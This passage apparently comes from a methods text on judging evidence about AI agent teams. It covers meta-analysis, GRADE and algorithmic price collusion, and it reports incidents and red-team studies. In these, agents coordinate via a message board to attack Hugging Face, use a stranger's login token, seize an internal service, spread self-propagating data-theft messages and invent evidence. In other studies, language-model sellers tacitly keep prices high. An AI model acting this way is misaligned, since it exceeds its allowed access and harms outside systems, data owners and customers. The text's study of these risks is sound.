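They also had no time to check the labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, but it was one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Having two people label 30 of the transcripts without seeing the model's answers would show how far to trust these percentages.

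### What might have happened without the board

The investigators had no comparison group, because they selected their main set of transcripts by use of the board. A simple comparison with the other agents would have misled them anyway. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

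$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

This fits Anderson's point that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

Some of the behaviour occurred without a group. In May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file used a stranger's login token on Hugging Face, apparently on its own initiative. Training may also explain part of the later attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. During that training, agents sometimes learned to contact one another through improvised channels.

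OpenAI could make a better comparison from its records. The first agents in the transcripts started about 20 hours before the earliest known messages. OpenAI could compare agents that started when a board existed with agents that started when none did, measuring how often agents in each group attacked outside systems in their first 20 hours. The comparison would include all agents with unsolved tasks, even those that never found the board.

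A stronger test would rebuild the setting in a sealed environment, with an imitation of Hugging Face, and run all the agents repeatedly with and without a board. Outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI has closed off access to the research model. The real attack counts as only one run, no matter how many agents joined it. It is strong evidence that contact between agents spread this attack, but very weak evidence of how much contact would add to the risk with other models or tasks.

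Claims of safety after an incident need the same scrutiny as claims of harm. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to break into systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions that customers get. Anyone relying on that figure should ask how many runs produced it and whether the agents could contact one another. If they could not, the figure is weak evidence of how a connected group would behave.

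### Three other ways to study live agents

Researchers can try to cause failures themselves instead of waiting for accidents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 during which twenty researchers tried to trick or break six agents. Each agent had an email account, permanent storage and control of a virtual machine. The agents could talk to their owners, other people and, in some cases, one another.

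In one of eleven case studies, a person asked an agent she did not own to keep a password secret, then pressed it to delete her email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program instead. The system had several agents, but the incident involved only one agent and one person, so it is not evidence of a team effect.

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. They also did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access. Their cases therefore show what can go wrong in a permissive setup.

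Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* reports deliberate attacks on a live internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. In one attack, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. One agent wrote 108 of the comments, so the total overstates how widely the accusation spread.

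In another attack, a message contained instructions to hand over the private data of the recipient's owner and pass the instructions on. It reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for over twelve minutes. A later Microsoft Research post describes such messages as spreading through "100+ agents", a much stronger claim than the six-agent test supports. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of passing the message on, it would get through six agents in a row about half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), but through 100 in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts.

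Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce these attacks, which is true of their spread but not of the weakness behind it. A researcher can send the same message to one agent and record whether it reveals the data and tries to pass the message on. Repeating this with 100 agents would give a far better estimate of that weakness than one chain of six, and might show which agents resist. Researchers still need a live network to find out whether repeated messages or other agents' reputations weaken resistance.

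Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a much larger sample. Shapira and colleagues report that it gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. But registrations do not show how many agents were active or how many people controlled them. An observer also cannot tell from a post whether the agent wrote it unprompted or on its owner's instructions. If 500 agents post similar threats against humans, they may have influenced one another, or one person may have given them all the same instruction.

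People may be heavily involved in what agents post. In *Agents of Chaos*, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted, even after being told to act autonomously. The timing of posts can partly show whether a person was involved. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so posts at regular intervals suggest automatic activity and irregular bursts suggest a person. However, an owner can change the interval, or write an instruction once and let the agent follow it on schedule. A better study would ask a random sample of owners for their prompts and logs, then report separately on posts that no person had requested.

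### Ten incidents among how many runs?

News reports usually give the number of incidents but not the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Without that denominator, nobody can calculate a rate. Suppose that ten agent teams have leaked medical details:

| | Ten leaks in 1,000 runs | Ten leaks in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 95% interval | 1 in 210 to 1 in 55 | 1 in 2.1 million to 1 in 540,000 |
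| Expected at a company with 500 runs a day | 5 a day | 1 every five and a half years |

The ten incident reports could look identical in both cases, even though the company should switch the team off in the first case, while in the second its clerks probably leak more often than the team does.

The denominator should include only runs in which the harm was possible. If 100,000 of the 10 million runs involved a file with a medical detail, the rate among those runs is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate across all runs.

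An investigator testing a claim about teams also needs the incident rate for single agents. Suppose single agents leaked data 40 times in 100,000 runs and teams leaked data 10 times in 1,000. Single agents had four times as many leaks, but teams leaked at 25 times the rate. Teams may have the higher rate because companies give them harder or riskier jobs, so the investigator should compare teams and single agents that did similar work with similar access.

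The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were 58% of the 1,200 on the board, or 3.5% of all the agents launched if OpenAI launched 20,000. Neither figure is the chance that another launch will end in an attack, because estimating that requires the number of comparable launches, including the uneventful ones.

### Reporting bias and near misses

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Harm that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it, so the public record probably overrepresents dramatic break-ins relative to internal failures such as payroll errors.

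Comparing incident counts can mislead if investigators detect a larger or smaller share of team incidents than of single-agent incidents. Suppose teams and single agents each leak data 100 times in 10,000 runs. If investigators catch 40 of the team leaks, because messages between agents leave a trail, but only 10 of the single-agent leaks, teams will appear to leak four times as often. Team leaks can also be harder to detect. In one of Microsoft's attacks, an agent passed on a request for private data in its own words, which removed any sign of the attacker. A company can measure the difference in detection by planting harmless fake leaks in both kinds of system and counting how many its staff find in each.

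Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, happen more often than disasters and can give warning of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several near misses. According to OpenAI's own report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the importance of the contact between agents.

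These warnings look obvious partly because investigators went back to look for them. Judging how useful they were requires knowing how often similar warnings occurred, including when no attack followed. If OpenAI had two alerts like the one on 27 June in a year and one preceded an attack, staff should stop the test every time. If it had 500, stopping every test might be impractical, and the company would need a way to identify the dangerous ones. It should therefore record every near miss when it happens, along with what staff decided and what followed.

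### Access to company logs

Outsiders can seldom calculate any of these rates, because companies hold the logs. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results. A buyer or regulator assessing those agents has to rely on the developer's assurances or on published incidents, which leave out most of what happens. The lack of disclosure does not show that the agents are unsafe or that their developers did no testing.

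Investigators still depend on the company when it invites them in. OpenAI set the scope of the work by Wijk and colleagues, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say that the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. But OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps, which greatly improved the report.

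The agreement excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine causes in training and test whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. To test claims about teams, the investigators would also need a random sample of uneventful runs, and supervised access to the model so that they could rerun events without contact between the agents.

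A company that wants to keep its logs private can still publish the number of runs by single agents and by teams, the number with access to sensitive systems, the incidents and near misses in each group, and how it looked for these events. A legal duty to report incidents would supply only part of this, since incident rates can't be calculated without the number of runs.

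## Reviewing a disputed body of studies

Someone who thinks teams of agents waste money can accurately cite Tran and Kiela, and someone who thinks the opposite can accurately cite Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis. A systematic review is meant to prevent such selective citation. The reviewers set their rules first, look for every study that meets them, and only then calculate the combined result.

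Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did part of this in his audit of nine studies for *PACE*. He calls the result a bounded synthesis, not a systematic review. The audit is a good worked example because he documented what he left out.

### From the question to the extracted results

Reviewers start by defining the team, the comparator and the outcome in their question. For example, they might ask whether communicating agents answer benchmark questions more accurately than one model that makes repeated attempts or has the same budget as the team. Reviewers who want to know whether teams leak private data need a different set of studies.

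Next, reviewers search for studies and record the databases, the search terms, the date, and every paper they rejected and why. In AI they have to include preprints, which researchers post before peer review, because much of the evidence exists only in that form. A preprint's findings can change, as Kim and colleagues' did when they added data, so reviewers should count all versions as one study, use the latest, and note what changed.

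Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked his first five studies without a search, to cover different ways of matching budgets. He then checked seven more papers against written criteria and accepted four. A paper had to report accuracy for a team and a single agent on the same questions, use objective scoring, and give the numbers in a table or in the text. Even neutral-sounding criteria like these affect the answer. He excluded one paper because it showed its results only in graphs. He took only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on two software benchmarks, because only one table had the figures he needed. The audit therefore omits their largest gain, in financial analysis, and their largest loss, in planning.

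Reviewers then copy out each result with its comparator and budget. The nine studies had 531 relevant rows, made up of 15 baselines and 516 team configurations. For each of six resources, the reviewer of these studies recorded whether the study controlled it, matched it approximately, measured it or left it out. He also checked 40 records against the original tables and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

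Studies of AI often share benchmarks, and several teams in one study usually share a baseline score. If that score is 3 points too low by bad luck, every team compared with it gains 3 points. Suppose six teams share one baseline and all the scores are equally uncertain. The six differences then have a correlation of 0.5, and the design effect used earlier for agents within a run gives

$$1 + (6-1) \times 0.5 = 3.5$$

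so the six comparisons carry about as much information as 6 / 3.5, or 1.7, independent ones.

Models can also become outdated while a review is under way. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) puts the typical time for a systematic review at 67 weeks. At that pace, a review begun in April 2026, when Shen and colleagues published their study of AI organisations, would appear in the summer of 2027. One remedy is a living review, which its editors update as studies appear, with results listed separately for each generation of models. Another is to automate some of the work, but this needs care. *MetaSyn* (Xie and Zhang, 2026) tested AI systems against 422 expert meta-analyses and found the systems "far from perfect". Huang and Lin's own system of 11 agents shows why the effects of using several agents are disputed. Using several agents made the selection of studies worse, but in data extraction it produced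 5.7 times as many poolable analyses as single models did.

### Judging bias: one method in two papers

Before pooling results, reviewers ask how each study could have favoured one side. For agent teams, they should check whether the team and the single agent had similar budgets, whether the researchers put as much effort into the single agent's prompts as into the team's, how many designs they tried, how they handled failed runs, and whether they invented the method they were testing.

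The last question matters for a method called MAS-Orchestra, in which a trained model designs a whole team for each task. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, introduced it and reported consistent improvements on public benchmarks. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, later tested it with five other automatic methods. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted the average lead from both papers:

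| MAS-Orchestra compared with | In its own paper | In the later audit |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one model | +12.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Several answers and a vote | +8.9 points | -2.4 points |

The teams' lead over a single answer in the first paper and their deficit against a vote in the second are 14.9 points apart. The stronger comparator accounts for 3.6 of those points. The other 11.3 reflect every other difference between the papers, so they should not all be attributed to inventors favouring their own method. The papers used different models and mostly different tasks. Both used BrowseComp-Plus for web research, but single agents averaged 1.1% on it in the first paper and 73.7% in the second, so even this benchmark was hardly the same test.

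The later audit is also less clear than its average suggests. These are its results with GPT-5, with the total cost in brackets:

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over five answers | MAS-Orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.1% ($7) | 87.4% ($46) | 85.5% ($42) |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9% ($34) | 33.9% ($116) | 37.6% ($147) |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 43.9% ($15) | 57.1% ($286) | 41.8% ($84) |
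| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 83.3% ($13) | 83.9% ($67) | 77.9% ($87) |
| SMFR (tracing investors' profits) | 48.5% ($147) | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) |

On three benchmarks a single answer scored higher and cost less than MAS-Orchestra, which counts against the method. On the other two, MAS-Orchestra beat the vote but cost more, so a vote over more answers might have matched it. The baseline scores are also biased upward, because Jwalapuram and colleagues reported the best score they observed for each baseline across their tests of the different methods. The best of six scores that differ only by chance will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean, so MAS-Orchestra's narrow loss on GPQA-Diamond doesn't show that it is worse than a single answer.

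The two papers share four authors, including *MAS-Orchestra*'s lead author. Because of this overlap, hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the lower scores, but the audit is not an independent replication.

### What the nine studies add up to

The audit also covers studies by Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues. The remaining four studies are Zhang and colleagues' *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Yang and colleagues' *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Smit and colleagues' *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024), and Wunderlich and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026).

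| Study | Configurations | Comparator | Team's average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 180 | Vote, budgets not matched | -7.3 |
| Ke and colleagues | 29 | Vote, budgets not reported | -7.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | 18 | One agent, same limit on steps | -4.2 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | 107 | Vote over five answers, costs measured | -4.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | 14 | Vote over the debaters' first answers | -3.1 |
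| Yang and colleagues | 42 | Vote, up to 16 samples on each side | -2.1 |
| Smit and colleagues | 28 | Vote, budgets not reported | -2.1 |
| Tran and Kiela | 96 | One agent, same limit on thinking tokens | -0.7 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 2 | Vote at roughly comparable cost | +2.0 |

Excluding Wunderlich and colleagues, who did not match budgets question by question, leaves 474 comparisons. The mean difference is -0.042, or 4.2 percentage points in favour of the single agent, and the team did no better than the single agent in 74% of comparisons. After allowing for chance, though, the team clearly lost 171 comparisons and clearly won 35, and the other 268 were too close to call.

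Five studies reported both a single answer and a vote over repeated samples, giving 318 comparisons. Teams appeared to beat the single answer in 123 of these, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the teams were compared with the vote. Voting raised the baseline by an average of 3.6 points, enough to erase a small lead, and only 15 of the 53 leads were large enough to distinguish from chance in the first place.

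Reviewers should pool results only if the average would be useful to someone. The mean deficit for teams was 5.1 points against votes and other sampled baselines, but only 1.2 points in the two studies that held teams and baselines to the same limit. Someone deciding whether to fund research on coordination should use the second number, although with only two studies it is hard to know whether the shared limit or something else about them explains the smaller deficit.

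### Why the two intervals disagree

To combine the studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converted accuracies into log odds. An accuracy of *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the effect is the logarithm of the team's odds minus the logarithm of the single agent's. Zero means no difference. The last column translates his results for a task on which the single agent scores 50%:

| | Log odds | Team's accuracy |
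|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | -0.195 | 45.1% |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | -0.323 to -0.067 | 42.0% to 48.3% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new study | -0.515 to +0.125 | 37.4% to 53.1% |

The confidence interval excludes zero and the prediction interval includes it. There is no contradiction, because they answer different questions. The confidence interval describes how well the studies pin down the average effect. The prediction interval describes where the result of the next study might fall, and studies differ from one another for real reasons, such as their models and tasks. Working backwards from the published intervals, the average has a standard error of about 0.053, and the true effects of different studies have a standard deviation of about 0.122. With a multiplier of 2.41 for so few studies,

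$$\text{average: } -0.195 \pm 2.41 \times 0.053$$

$$\text{new study: } -0.195 \pm 2.41 \times \sqrt{0.053^2 + 0.122^2}$$

More studies would shrink the standard error of the average effect (0.053) but not the standard deviation between studies (0.122). Even with unlimited studies, if that spread stayed the same, the prediction interval would still run from about -0.43 to +0.04. On these figures, teams would do better on average in roughly one new study in ten.

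Individual teams vary much more than study averages do. About 93% of the variation in the results comes from real differences between comparisons within the same studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. For the investors task, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a team by hand in which one agent reads the problem, others look up prices and calculate profits, and ordinary program code assigns the work and picks the winner. With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5% and the vote scored 57.0%. With the older GPT-4o, they scored 22.6% and 22.1%. Much of the gain may come from the program code, which the vote did not have. A company considering a design like this will learn little from an average of -4.2 points.

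### Applying the same rules to the audit

The biggest problem with the audit is how it selected studies. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, so a negative average is unsurprising. For 14 of the 15 named team designs, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not extract results from the paper that introduced the design, where favourable results are most likely to appear. He had reasons to distrust such papers, but a systematic review would include them, mark them as biased, and show the average with and without them. The confidence interval does not cover this uncertainty because it treats the studies as a fair sample.

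He did not preregister the synthesis either. To show that his analytical choices had not produced the result, he ran 288 versions of the analysis, and all of them gave a negative average. This is reassuring about the statistics, but rerunning the analysis could not add studies he had never looked for.

The 180 configurations from Zhang and colleagues are also a concern because they make up over a third of the total. Without them, the mean difference shrinks from -4.2 to -2.9 points, and the pooled log odds from -0.195 to -0.145, with an interval that still excludes zero. The result is more sensitive to how strongly errors within a study are correlated. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 across each whole study raises the interval's upper limit above zero, to +0.007, and assuming 0.8 raises it to +0.059.

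The claim that all eight averages are negative also depends on which comparisons are included. Half of the comparisons from Tran and Kiela involve their chain of agents, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi himself classifies as one model refining its own work. Without those comparisons, Tran and Kiela's average rises from -0.7 to +0.2 points.

Finally, the audit measures accuracy, which bears on whether teams do worse work. It does not measure leaks, sabotage or damage to outsiders, so a regulator who cites the -4.2 points as evidence that agent teams are dangerous is using the wrong outcome.

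### Grading certainty

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to state how far they trust a body of evidence. It has four levels:

- High: the true effect is very probably close to the estimate.
- Moderate: it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
- Low: it may well be substantially different.
- Very low: it is likely to be substantially different.

Reviewers start by rating evidence from randomised experiments as high certainty, and usually rate observational evidence, such as incident reports, as low certainty. They then lower the rating for each serious problem. They can also raise it for observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

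The table applies this to two claims. The first is that teams are on average no more accurate on benchmark questions than a single agent given repeated attempts or an equal budget. The second is that teams working in real offices behave less ethically than single agents. The main evidence for the second claim is the work of Shen and colleagues and the follow-up by Srinivasan and colleagues. The ratings are judgements, and another reviewer could reach different ones.

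| | No more accurate on benchmarks | Less ethical in real offices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | Some baselines are too strong, but omitting that study changes little | AI judges exaggerated the gap, and some runs had no score: down one |
| Inconsistency | Sizes vary, but nearly all the averages point the same way | With one model, the gap was 59 points on one task and 3 on another: down one |
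| Indirectness | None, as the claim is about benchmarks | Simulated jobs, mostly with one company's models: down one |
| Imprecision | The interval for the average excludes a gain | Not the main problem |
| Missing studies | No systematic search, and mostly sceptical audits: down one | Too few studies to tell |
| Certainty | Moderate | Very low |

A stricter reviewer could lower the first claim's rating to low, because the interval includes zero under some assumptions about correlated errors. The rating applies only to the models in the studies. The evidence is indirect for the newest models, so the rating would drop another level for them.

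A very low rating means that the estimate is a poor guide to the size of the harm, which could still be likely or large. The rating does not count against Shen and colleagues' own, narrower claim that such cases exist, because a few sound experiments can establish that.

### Settling what pooling cannot

If every study has the same flaw, averaging their results only makes the flawed answer look more precise. Correcting it requires new evidence from sources without that flaw.

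In an independent replication, people with no stake in a result try to obtain it again. Four of the six automatic methods that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested came from other groups, and all four did worse on average than a vote over five answers. More usefully, the tests changed the explanation of what such methods do. One of them, AFlow, searches for the best way to organise a team. Half of the 14 designs it settled on just gave the model the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which amounts to a vote. But Jwalapuram and colleagues used newer models and harder tasks than the inventors had, and in some tests they cut short a method's usual search. A better replication would first repeat the original experiment exactly and then change one thing at a time.

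In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. This goes further than preregistration, because researchers no longer need an exciting finding to get published. A 2020 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS tried this approach, reviewing proposals before researchers ran the experiments. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from psychology, where *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Even so, researchers should expect a similar drop in a field where nearly every new team design beats its baseline.

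In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much, and one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The exercise did show that much of their dispute was about timing, since they gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years (40% and 30%). Barrie and Törnberg and their critics would be good candidates for such a collaboration on agent teams, since they have not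 agreed on a new game and on which result would settle their dispute.

When a decision cannot wait for an experiment, structured expert elicitation is better than asking a few well-known people for their opinions. The organisers put precise questions to a varied group, collect each person's probabilities separately, and have them explain their reasons before revising their answers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If there were also controls on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate was 0.4%. This gave officials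 a rough estimate of how much the controls might reduce the risk.

The same study also shows why experts' estimates need checking. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but a model had already reached it by the time the institute published. For agent teams, organisers could ask experts to predict the results of 20 experiments that are about to finish, then give more weight to the experts who predict well. An expert who predicts that messages will double the leak rate in all 20 experiments, but is right about only two, should have little influence on a rule about messages.

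## A claim followed from theory to law: pricing algorithms that collude

Legislators have already acted on the claim that interacting pricing programs can together keep prices high at customers' expense. Economists have studied this claim with mathematics, simulations, data from a real market and experiments on language models, so we can compare the evidence with what the laws prohibit.

### What counts as collusion

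Competitors collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding one another for high prices and punishing price cuts. Collusion is explicit if they agree to do this, perhaps by email, and tacit if they do it only by watching and reacting to one another's prices. Competition law in most countries targets the agreement, so tacit collusion is usually legal.

Suppose two cafés sell similar sandwiches that cost $1 each to make. Each café's daily sales are 100 − 20 × its own price + 10 × its rival's price.

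| Prices (A, B) | Sandwiches sold per day (A, B) | Daily profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| $4, $4 | 60, 60 | $180, $180 |
| $5, $5 | 50, 50 | $200, $200 |
| $4, $5 | 70, 40 | $210, $160 |

If the cafés open for only one day, each earns more at $4 than at $5, whatever the other charges. When both charge $4, neither can earn more if it alone changes its price. Economists call this outcome the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium and use it as the competitive benchmark.

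If the cafés open every day, matching a high price can pay. Suppose both charge $5, and B will respond to any cut by charging $4 from the next day on. By cutting its price, A gains $10 on the first day and loses $20 on every later day. If a dollar earned tomorrow is worth *δ* dollars today, A does better to stay at $5 when

$$\frac{200}{1-\delta} \ge 210 + \frac{180\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

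A café that opens every day easily meets this condition. The result also depends on how fast B reacts. If B took a week to notice the cut, A would gain $70 first, and B would have to keep its price low for at least four days to make the cut unprofitable. Software can react much sooner, which is one reason Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, expect it to make collusion easier.

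### Simulated sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, so each table had 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* in situation *s* and earning profit *π*, the program updates one entry:

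$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate *α* is the weight on the new experience, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they experimented less as time passed. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain:

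$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

A single owner of both cafés would charge $5.50 and earn $202.50 from each, so two cafés charging $5 have a profit gain of 20 / 22.5, or 89%. The programs' average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the first program worse off. The researchers also removed conditions that collusion requires. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut,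 earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the programs gave future profits little weight (*δ* = 0.35), the gain fell to 16%, and up to about 12 points of that could come from the limited list of prices.

This is strong evidence that such programs can learn to collude, but at typical settings they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. With one price change an hour, that would take 97 years. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm, and object that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but say that prices start to rise long before learning is complete.

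The simulated markets were also simple. Random changes in demand lowered the gain from 85% to between 70% and 80%, while adding sellers lowered it to 64% with three and 56% with four. People also collude tacitly. In early laboratory studies, they often did so in markets with two sellers and almost never in markets with four or more, although in some later studies groups of three or four did about as well as the programs. Werner argues in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* that regulators need this human comparison to know whether software makes markets worse.

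### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed data, but no public record showed which stations used pricing software. They inferred it from how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available.

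Stations that expected their margins to rise may have been more eager to buy the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for encouragement from head office, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. The method fails if head offices made other changes at the same time that affected margins.

Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, give these estimates:

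| Stations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | About +15% |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopted | Almost +40% |

The estimates changed between versions. An early working paper by Assad put the average increase in margins at 9%, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The margin is also only a small part of the price. If a station keeps 8 cents per litre, a 40% increase in its margin adds about 3 cents per litre to what drivers pay.

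The lower two rows come closest to measuring an interaction effect. Margins did not rise at stations whose rival had not adopted the software, or at stations with no competitors. They should have risen in both cases if the software raised margins only by predicting demand better. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Some of that difference comes from the method, because a faster reaction to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters.

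At least two other explanations remain. One is that competing stations may have bought the same software, which could then have coordinated their prices centrally. Harrington (2024) says that a product from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. Clark and Ershov could not observe which stations shared a vendor, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of the software. Another explanation is that software can change prices quickly. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows mathematically that frequent automatic price changes can raise prices even if no seller uses the traditional strategies of collusion.

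People who cite the study in policy debates may leave out these doubts. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, an article about EU rules for reporting AI incidents, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) state as fact that German fuel prices rose because pricing algorithms reacted to each other. But Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

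### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about training time because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Prices were above the competitive level by the last 50 of 300 periods.

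The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to those of a monopoly. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2:

| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
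| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that repeats the profit goal | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2's profit gain was therefore about 43%, well below GPT-4's gain with the same prompt. The tendency was still present after two years of progress in language models, but it was weaker in this test.

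Fish and colleagues then tested one possible cause. They reset the runs to earlier points, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally set. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore influenced their prices, although a single sentence had only a small effect, and the 3,024 observations about price wars all came from 42 runs.

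The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning study. When a rival's price was $1 lower, an agent's next price was on average 10 cents lower with the first prompt and 2 cents lower with the second. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but it does not show that an agent would have lost money by cutting its price. They also use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly than Calvano and colleagues do, to mean high prices that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing them to.

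Sellers in a real market differ more than two copies of GPT-4. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar game, mostly using DeepSeek-R1 models:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to focus on short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
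| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

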